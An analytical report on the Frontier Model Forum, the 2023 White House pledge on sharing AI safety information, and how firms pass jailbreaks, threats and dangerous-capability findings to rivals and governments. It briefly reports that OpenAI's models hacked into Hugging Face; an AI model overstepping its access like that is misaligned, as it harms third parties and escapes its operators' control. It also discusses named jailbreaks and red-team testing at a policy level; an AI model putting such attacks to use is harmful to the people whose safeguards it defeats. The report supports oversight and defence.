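# The Frontier Model Forum and the 2023 White House pledge to share AI safety information

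## What the companies promised and how the Forum was presented

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body for companies that build frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, the same four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. In the second, the information-sharing pledge, they committed to work toward telling one another and governments about the risks of their models. The Forum has since been the founding companies' main response to that pledge.

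The commitments followed months of contact between the White House and the leading developers. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House fact sheet for the July event, reports that President Biden and Vice President Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request. The four companies at the May meeting later founded the Forum.

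The commitments created no new legal duty. The text set no penalty and named no agency to check compliance, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In September 2023, eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, agreed to a second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which had the same clause on duration.

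### The wording of the pledge

The pledge consists of a title and four sentences in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and the same wording appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The title commits companies to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent (unplanned) capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards, commonly called jailbreaks. Under that wording, a company can work toward sharing information for years without achieving it.

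In the opening sentence, the companies only recognise the importance of information sharing, common standards and best practices. Their one firm commitment comes next, when they "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The example given is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. On its face, then, the pledge requires a forum for writing standards.

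Information about risks does not come up until the third sentence, which says the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities and emerging threats, and can host technical working groups. A forum that did neither would still meet the description. The last sentence is somewhat firmer, since companies "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia. But engaging with a government is a weaker commitment than telling it what a model can do, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets the companies decide what is appropriate.

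A scope clause at the head of the commitments limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The pledge mentions no particular models, though it refers throughout to "frontier" safety and capabilities, so the clause probably does little to narrow the pledge, whose looseness comes from its verbs.

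The White House fact sheet described the same promise in much stronger terms, saying that the companies "commit to sharing information" with one another, with governments, and with universities and civil society groups. It omits the qualifiers "work toward", "can" and "as appropriate". It also says companies will share information with academics and civil society groups, whereas the full text only requires companies to engage with them. The fact sheet is weaker in one respect, because it lists best practices, attempts to circumvent safeguards and technical collaboration but leaves out dangerous capabilities. Someone who read only the fact sheet would reasonably have expected a working exchange of information, rather than the forum that the full pledge led readers to expect.

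Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, called the whole set of commitments "vague and voluntary", the privacy trade body IAPP reported that month. The vagueness may matter more than the lack of a penalty, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to work toward something. A clearly broken public promise could still have consequences, since US consumer-protection law already lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that make deceptive claims about AI, a power one of its commissioners had stressed that April.

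The government's request itself still had some value. Rivals that exchange information risk trouble under antitrust law. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, suggested that White House endorsement might ease that worry.

Taken together, the title, the four sentences and the fact sheet yield four tests:

1. A forum exists, and the company belongs to it.
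2. Information about risks passes between companies.
3. Information about risks reaches governments.
4. Companies engage people outside industry and government, in universities and civil society.

The pledge's only firm duty is to belong to a forum. For example, a company could join an industry body, send staff to its meetings and help write a guide to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. That same year, its testers could discover a prompt that gets its model to give advice on making weapons, and suspect that the prompt works on competitors' models too. The company could then fix its own model without telling its rivals, the government, outside researchers or anyone else. It would still have kept the letter of the pledge, because it belongs to a forum that develops best practices and could have carried the warning.

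A company could point to a forum other than the Frontier Model Forum, such as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group that NIST later convened to develop AI guidance.

### The launch

The companies were already planning a forum when they went to the White House. In a list of its own commitments dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it would work with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies to "identify or establish a focused forum". The forum would recommend standards for evaluating safety and security issues, clear enough for third parties to check independently. The four companies would update the White House on progress at the end of 2023. This plan almost certainly led to the Frontier Model Forum.

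In the same list, Microsoft also promised to take part in an "approved multistakeholder exchange" of information between the private and public sectors about critical threats to highly capable models. It did not connect this exchange to the forum, and said of its design only that it supported exploring "appropriate models". So a week before the forum launched, Microsoft, one of its founders, was treating the standards forum and the information exchange as separate projects.

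On 26 July, Anthropic and its three partners jointly announced the Forum and gave it four aims (Anthropic, 2023): to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and to support the use of AI on large social problems. For the coming year, they promised to concentrate on best practices, research (starting with a public library of tests for frontier models) and information sharing. The Forum would "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies, governments and other stakeholders to share information on AI safety and risks. These mechanisms were to follow the practice of responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

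This goes further than the pledge. The White House text left open whether a forum would be used to share risk information at all, but the founders now said theirs would have mechanisms for doing so and planned the work for the coming year.

The announcement does not mention the White House commitments, though it credits "the US and UK governments", the European Union, the OECD and the G7 with important contributions. Some of its wording still clearly resembles that of the commitments. The heading on information sharing "among companies and governments" repeats a phrase from the pledge's title, and the examples of social problems (climate change, cancer detection, cyber threats) follow those in the eighth commitment in the same order. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) carries the same text under a short summary by OpenAI, which promises information sharing "among policymakers and industry"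 and does not mention the pledge either.

Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as those exceeding "the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excluded every model already on the market. In practice, only the few developers at the leading edge qualified. Academics and civil society groups could not become members, but the founders promised to consult them on the Forum's design in the following weeks and to set up an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide its priorities.

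Ee and O'Brien thought the Forum lent weight to the commitments, but noted that three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were missing from it. They added that these companies could still share information in a more limited or ad hoc way. A company outside any forum might therefore pass on a warning that a member withholds.

### Who claimed that the Forum met the pledge

In July the founders said very little to connect the Forum with the White House commitments. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) endorsed the commitments and linked to the company's detailed list, but the post itself did not mention the Forum. Google's post for the same occasion, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, promised to keep "sharing information and best practices", but the groups it named were the Partnership on AI, which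 brings companies together with civil society, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. None of the four executives quoted in the Forum's launch announcement referred to the White House.

The explicit claims came from Google and Microsoft in the following months. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, an undated progress report apparently from the autumn of 2023, went through the commitments by number and listed the Forum first under the second. This is the clearest statement by any founder that the Forum fulfills the pledge. But Google described the Forum as a body "to develop standards and benchmarks", which is evidence only for the forum test. The other entries under the same heading were a framework for synthetic media and information-sharing sessions, including a safety kiosk at a conference of state legislators. Google did not report telling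 another company or a government about a dangerous capability or a jailbreak.

On 27 October 2023, just before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) that the Forum was helping it meet its pledge. It listed the Forum's launch along with work on red-teaming and with other industry groups, and wrote that these initiatives "advance our White House Commitments on information sharing" and on evaluation standards. The UK government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including model reporting and information sharing. In its full reply, Microsoft said that it was working through the Forum "to scope" a process by which developers could receive and share information about vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities. The channel was therefore still being planned three months after the Forum's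 launch.

OpenAI's statement came closest to describing what was pledged, though it did not say that the Forum fulfilled the pledge. In an update for the same summit, dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) reported that since making the commitments it had started a working group within the Forum to create a mechanism for disclosing dangerous capabilities among AI labs. The mechanism "will aim to enable" confidential disclosure, at first on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on abilities such as self-replication and deception. The pledge covers these subjects, but OpenAI described the mechanism in the future tense and did not mention governments as recipients.

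The introduction to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described the July commitments as a baseline for collective action. It also presented the Forum as a way to drive discussion of open questions, but did not connect the Forum to the commitments.

Anthropic is the oddest case of the four. Its public page on its voluntary commitments is where one would most expect it to tie the Forum to the 2023 White House commitments, but it does not do so there. On the version dated 19 November 2024, Anthropic listed its Forum membership first under information sharing and tied that work to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and two sets of promises from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The White House commitments appear only in a general list at the foot of the page, and Anthropic did not link them to any activity it described. On the version of 23 July 2026, Anthropic again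 listed the Forum first and tied it to the G7 and Seoul promises but not the White House ones. The omission is weak evidence of anything deliberate, since Anthropic notes on both versions that its commitments overlap considerably.

### Membership, governance and the pledge after 2025

The founders had said they would draw up a charter and funding arrangements and run the Forum through a working group and an executive board. By early November 2023 it had an executive director, Chris Meserole. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him calling for clear standards and best practices. AI companies fund the Forum. Its members also backed an AI Safety Fund, which Microsoft counted toward a different White House commitment, the one on research into societal risks.

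Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. That left Inflection as the only one of the seven original signatories outside the Forum.

Google's progress report, Microsoft's October post, OpenAI's summit update and Anthropic's 2024 page do not mention the advisory board, so it is unclear from these documents whether the founders ever appointed anyone. The board was the only permanent role the launch announcement offered to people outside the companies, so its absence from them counts against the Forum on the test of engaging outsiders. The mechanism for sharing information also took longer than the founders had suggested. The Forum announced an agreement allowing member firms to share certain risk information in confidence in March 2025, twenty months after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* presents the agreement as the first of its kind.

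By then the administration that had secured the pledge was out of office. In March 2025 People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a finding by the watchdog group The Midas Project that Anthropic had deleted the Biden-era commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The page dated November 2024 lists the commitments, but it cannot be used to establish when they were on the website, because at least part of its text was written after that date. It also describes Anthropic's Economic Index, a research project that began in February 2025.

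The pledge was to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so it did not automatically end with the Biden presidency. Some regulation has since been enacted. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, which it distinguishes from its voluntary safety policy. It is unclear whether a state law like this releases the companies from a promise made to the federal government, and the pledge does not designate anyone to decide.

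## How companies share information through the Forum

### Twenty months without an agreement

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, which OpenAI also posted on 25 October 2023 as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the founding firms said they were developing a "responsible disclosure process" for frontier labs. Labs would use it to tell one another about vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous capabilities they had found, and about ways to mitigate them. The firms added that some of them had already discovered capabilities relevant to national security, and that this work could serve as a case study. They did not say whether the firms that made those discoveries had told the others.

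The Forum reported no such exchange over the following year. Its *Year in Review* (2023), by Meserole, listed the first workstreams, the AI Safety Fund and meetings with outside experts. An update of 29 August 2024 used the term "information-sharing", but to mean publishing the Forum's lessons on best practice for the public and policymakers. By then the Forum had internal standing groups of biosafety and cybersecurity specialists. Their members may well have traded findings at their regular meetings, but the Forum did not report this.

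The Forum's only account of firms warning one another in this period is a short passage in its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum wrote that it had "explored preliminary briefings of key lessons from member firm publications" and had helped notify researchers at other firms. The publications were several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. The word "publications" suggests that much of the content was already public or soon would be, so the value of the briefings depends on how early they came.

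Competitors learned of at least one jailbreak before the public did. When Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* on 2 April 2024, it said it had briefed other AI developers in advance and shared the details in confidence with researchers at competing companies and in academia. This is probably one of the jailbreaks the Forum was referring to. But the Forum did not name the jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not mention the Forum, so the Forum's role in the warning is uncertain.

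The evidence on OpenAI's threat reports is weaker. These public reports describe accounts that OpenAI has banned for scams, influence operations and hacking. OpenAI had been publishing them for a year by the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). It also passed some findings directly to other companies. For example, after banning accounts linked to a romance scam, OpenAI shared what it knew with industry peers, and Meta then traced the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. Meta sent OpenAI a lead on another scam. In these cases Meta was acting at least partly as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI did not credit the Forum with the exchange. Nothing public shows that the Forum's briefings contained anything the published reports had left out.

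Companies could also warn each other without any forum. In spring 2024, Microsoft described a jailbreak called Crescendo and said it had quickly sent its technical findings to other AI vendors so that they could check their own systems. Microsoft did not mention the Forum either.

### What the companies signed

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement on sharing information about frontier AI. There were six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had spent the past year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up the legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

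- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. A jailbreak is one example.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A firm might share technical traces of a group trying to break in.
- **Capabilities of concern** are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon.

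These categories are narrower than the pledge, whose title refers to trust and safety risks in general. A romance scam run with ChatGPT's help, like the one OpenAI reported, does not clearly fit any of them. The Forum defends the narrow scope in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, arguing that a short list of severe risks brings together the teams who build the defences and spares them large numbers of reports they cannot use.

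Sharing is voluntary, and at first only member firms could take part. The agreement allows signatories to send information, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that it requires them to. A member that found a serious flaw and did not share it would apparently not breach the agreement. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text, so outsiders cannot check for exceptions or penalties.

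The May 2026 brief gives more detail on what recipients may do with the information. It lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests, planning for incidents and doing safety research. Another is generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap. The limits matter because the same information can have commercial value. For instance, a developer could use a set of difficult hacking tasks to test whether a model is dangerous, but could also train a model on them to make it better at hacking.

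### Why rivals need legal protection

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive information can help them reach or police such agreements. A warning about a jailbreak carries little of this risk, but a report on a dangerous capability in an unreleased model carries more because it reveals to rivals what a competitor is building and perhaps when it will be ready. If several firms then delayed their releases, a court might ask whether they had agreed to do so.

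According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were revising guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had last issued in 2000. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted in writing to a House subcommittee on 4 June, called for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. The firms had signed their agreement more than a year earlier, so it had evidently not removed the legal doubt.

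A lawsuit that September showed why company lawyers might be cautious. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers six days later, alleging an illegal agreement. The complaint does not prove that anyone broke the law, and it concerns slowing development, which is very different from warning a rival about a flaw. Still, public statements of support were enough to get three of the Forum's founders sued within a week. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of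 OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for one.

It is unclear how much antitrust protection companies lack. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes already give AI companies more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Sharing threat information should be easier to defend than such an agreement. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on a small news site, mentions a July 2026 Senate bill that would exempt this kind of sharing. If that account is right, at least some legislators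 think current law is not clear enough. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broader exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Sharing information can also expose trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, a company may have to reveal how its filters operate or how it trained the model to refuse. If it gives these details to a competitor that has no duty to keep them confidential, it can lose its legal protection for them and its competitive lead. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property, and the limits on use are presumably part of this.

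The information itself can also be dangerous. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on several models, and each additional recipient could leak it. The Forum's biosafety group faced a similar problem with test results, and in March 2025 it proposed sorting them into three tiers: those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a firm should keep to itself.

In its May brief, the Forum also argues that companies would share less if telling a rival about a problem triggered a duty to report it to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, though also convenient for companies that would prefer fewer reporting duties.

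### A hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose that testers at a member firm find a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a cyberattack, and suspect that rivals' models have the same weakness. (This case is hypothetical.)

The firm first decides whether to tell anyone. A jailbreak clearly falls in the first category, even if no one has exploited it, because the Forum regards voluntary sharing as the right channel for near misses and early warning signs. But the Forum has not published a deadline for sharing or said how severe a problem must be before a firm should share it.

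If the firm goes ahead, it can send what the Forum calls "information and artifacts", which would cover a written description of the technique and the working prompts. It could also send its own fix. The founders' 2023 plan included mitigations, and members have since exchanged safety protocols.

The recipients would be staff at other member firms, most likely those responsible for safeguards. It is not publicly known whether a report goes to all five other members or only to those the sender chooses, or whether the Forum's own staff see the contents. Developers outside the Forum would not receive reports through this channel. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was not one of the six members in June 2026, so its users would depend on SpaceXAI being warned directly or finding the problem itself.

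A recipient can run the prompts against its own models and fix any failures. It can also add the technique to its regular tests, adjust its monitoring to catch similar attempts, or create training examples that teach the model to refuse. It would not be permitted to use the information to tell customers that the sender's model is unsafe.

Almost nothing is public about what happens next. In software security, someone who reports a flaw often gives the vendor a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing. The Forum has not described an equivalent, nor said whether recipients must confirm receipt, tell the sender whether their models were vulnerable, or fix the problem. It also has not said who checks that recipients respect the limits on use. These gaps matter because a warning protects the public only if the recipient acts on it. When Microsoft shared Crescendo directly, it let each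 vendor decide what action to take, and the Forum's channel may well work the same way.

### What the members report having shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) described the agreement and its three categories but did not describe anything members had sent. Almost eleven months after announcing the agreement, the Forum reported in a progress update that member firms had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* dates the update to 16 February 2026.

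The update mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A developer can run a whole repository of jailbreaks against each new model, which makes it more useful than a single warning. The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as how a virus spreads. The resources are documents on emerging practice for how models should respond and datasets for testing the models, and they focus on biological and cyber risks.

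The Forum does not say in the update how many reports members exchanged or when, and it names no contributing firm or specific fix. Taken literally, its statement covers all three categories of information, but its examples relate mainly to vulnerabilities and defences. None describes one company telling another that its model had developed a dangerous capability, the category OpenAI had emphasised in 2023.

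Security is a good reason to withhold some of this information. Publishing the jailbreaks would help attackers, and a precise date might let them work out which model was vulnerable. Naming contributors could embarrass the firms that shared most, since a firm that reports a jailbreak usually reveals that its own model failed. These concerns apply only weakly to yearly totals. The Forum could publish how many reports members sent, how many firms contributed and how many reports led to a fix without revealing any prompts. OpenAI publishes detailed case studies of malicious users it has banned, which is arguably harder to do safely.

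In its May 2026 brief, the Forum went further and said that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it again gave no example. The Forum is also not independent of these firms, since all six board members listed in its annual report work for them, most in policy or public affairs. The claim that firms shared information is probably true, because the Forum described specific kinds of material. But its statements don't show whether firms shared information a few times or hundreds of times.

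### Sharing information about copied models

The most detailed public account of a single use of the channel is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, published on 6 April 2026. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider queries someone else's model on a huge scale, in breach of the provider's terms, to copy its abilities.

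The companies have a commercial interest in stopping this copying. A copier can acquire abilities for the price of the queries, which is far less than the original developer spent to create them, and then compete with that developer.

There is also a safety argument, which Meserole set out in his June testimony. Distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use those abilities without a company watching for misuse. Foreign rivals could also use distillation to speed up their AI development, and state-linked hackers could use the resulting models against the United States. As evidence of misuse, Meserole cited cyberattacks carried out with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that others have accused of distilling American models.

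The argument has some force, but part of it applies to any openly released model, because users can often strip the safeguards however the developer trained it. Distillation adds danger mainly by getting capable models to more people sooner. The size of that added danger depends on how much distillation contributes to the copier's progress, which Meserole did not estimate.

Sharing information about distillation also fits the pledge only loosely. The pledge covers attempts to circumvent safeguards, but a distiller can learn a great deal from harmless questions. Mass querying in breach of a provider's terms looks more like the unauthorised access in the 2025 agreement's "threats" category. The exchange therefore probably serves both purposes, with the commercial one stronger. Copying hurts all three companies in much the same way, and each gains by helping the others spot it. But a firm that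 reports a jailbreak may expose its own weakness and help a competitor improve its product. Cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that companies would share warnings that put them at a disadvantage.

It may also be legally awkward, since the three companies are cooperating against firms that compete with them. Meserole told the subcommittee that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", but did not say whether members were already sharing information about it.

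### Companies outside the Forum

In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to test voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and described the sharing so far as a pilot among the six members. Meserole listed the same six in June, and the Forum's information-sharing page then listed no outside participants.

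Expansion would help because attackers can turn to a model whose developer never received the warning. But it would also make the channel harder to protect. The Forum says information sharing depends heavily on trust, and a new participant would gain access to working jailbreaks and details of competitors' defences. Chinese developers would be the most difficult candidates, as the founders suspect some of them of copying their models.

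The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that in September 2026 three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hoped to launch a separate body for AI safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Standards are one of the Forum's main jobs, so the two could overlap. It is unclear whether the new body would also pass warnings between companies.

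## What reached governments and the public

The companies pledged to share information with governments as well as with each other. A government can learn about a model's risks through the Forum, through an agreement with an individual company, or through a law that requires the company to report them. The only public evidence of confidential access concerns companies' direct dealings with the US government, not sharing through the Forum.

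### Advice from the Forum

The 2025 agreement covered only member firms. In February 2026 the Forum listed channels with governments among its future aims, and in its May brief it still planned to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

The Forum's contribution to governments has been public advice. It sent US agencies at least five written comments between September 2024 and March 2026. *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) responded to draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and *FMF US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response* (2024) offered "initial viewpoints" on assessing chemical and biological risks. *FMF Response* (2025) was the Forum's contribution to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) covered testing, and *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) covered AI agents, which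 carry out tasks with little supervision. Anyone can read these comments, so a company is unlikely to use one to disclose that its unreleased model could help build a weapon.

The Forum also briefed officials in person. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 it presented the argument of its May brief, which separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is continuous and usually voluntary, and knowledge moves in several directions. Its purpose is to prevent harm.
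- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under severe time pressure.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In such a case, cutting off the models' access is incident response, and notifying a state agency is incident reporting. Information sharing includes warning other developers that their models might do the same and telling a government about worrying test results months before anything goes wrong.

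The pledge was about this kind of sharing. In the Forum's own example of sharing with a government, a developer briefs an agency on a new capability or early red-teaming results, and the Forum has no role. The Forum also stated in its workshop slides that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The brief also warns that requiring reports does not give an agency the capacity to act on them, which is equally true of voluntary briefings.

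### Meserole's testimony

Meserole mainly argued to the House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. Most leading models in early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the trend. His evidence on particular models was already public and came from company reports, research papers and tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

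The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes his estimate that foreign models once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six, a change he linked to distillation. In a fuller transcript published by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he says that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. Members had not discussed how to counter it. This fits the earlier press report that three members were exchanging information to detect copying, and suggests that their cooperation stopped there.

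Meserole also told the subcommittee that leading developers had "bilateral" agreements with government agencies, while the Forum ran a multilateral mechanism "among industry". This is good evidence that the Forum's channel did not carry confidential information to the government, at least up to then. Forum staff may have passed some on informally, but neither the Forum nor any agency has reported it.

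Meserole then said that new AI capabilities had caught policymakers off guard three times in three or four years, most recently with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although experts had seen each advance coming. He took this as a reason for closer ties between companies and government. His account also amounts to a criticism of the existing arrangements, because Anthropic and OpenAI had by then belonged to the Forum for almost three years, and its public guidance had evidently not prepared Congress.

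Representative Seth Magaziner credited Anthropic with alerting the government and major technology firms before making Mythos widely available. He worried that the next developer might not do the same.

One obstacle to sharing is that companies don't know what happens to information once an agency has it. In his written statement, Meserole asked for clear rules on when agencies might have to disclose sensitive material that companies volunteered. A firm is unlikely to send an agency a working jailbreak if a rival or a journalist could later request a copy.

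### Company agreements with government testers

In August 2024 two of the Forum's founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set terms for the Institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

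NIST linked these agreements to the 2023 pledge, saying the evaluations would build on the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. In one respect, giving testers access to a model is a stronger form of disclosure than a briefing, because they can find dangers that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. But access is not quite what the pledge described, since a company can provide a model without revealing what its own tests found.

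The arrangement continued under the new administration. The Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

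NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals could otherwise hide, such as the ability to explain how to make a pathogen. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not break the total down by company or say how many evaluations led a developer to change a model. Still, the total is much firmer evidence that non-public information reached a government than anything the Forum has published about its own channel.

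Forum membership does not reliably show which companies gave this access. xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed an agreement with CAISI without being a member. Meta had been a member for two years but still had no review agreement on 24 June 2026, when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models. Neither of NIST's two announcements mentions Amazon, another member.

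Membership of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium is even weaker evidence that a company told the government about a risk. A company could help draft guidance without giving NIST a model or an unpublished test result, and it would have good reason not to reveal either in front of so many other members. Showing that a company had told the government about a risk would require evidence of a particular disclosure, or at least of access like CAISI's.

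### The 2026 pre-release review

President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a review process with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, drawing on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, should get early access.

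The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. It is also narrower than the pledge, because it covers models based on tests of their cyber abilities and not, for instance, on tests related to biological weapons.

Outsiders cannot tell how the review works in practice. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies met officials in Washington on 4 August to go over a draft framework that the White House did not plan to publish. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September.

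The word "voluntary" is also only partly accurate. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Forlini describes all three cases as dealings between the government and a single company. The export controls on Anthropic's models gave other developers a strong commercial reason to cooperate.

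Witnesses at the June hearing disagreed about the order. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, welcomed the voluntary approach because he thought wide access to strong models would help defenders more than attackers. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nothing in the order would stop agencies from hoarding the software flaws they discovered with early access and using them for surveillance. His objection also applies to the pledge, which treats telling a government about a danger as a safety measure. Telling a government improves safety only if the government uses what it learns to protect people.

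### Reporting laws and the pledge's end date

Laws now require some disclosure. The European Union, California and New York regulate developers of frontier models, but the US federal government does not, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way. At the June hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez described the California and New York laws as requiring companies to disclose their safeguards and report safety incidents. Illinois legislators had just sent their governor a bill that would also require outside audits.

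A report filed under one of these laws shows that a company obeyed the law, but it is not evidence that the company kept the pledge, and the Forum deserves no credit for the report.

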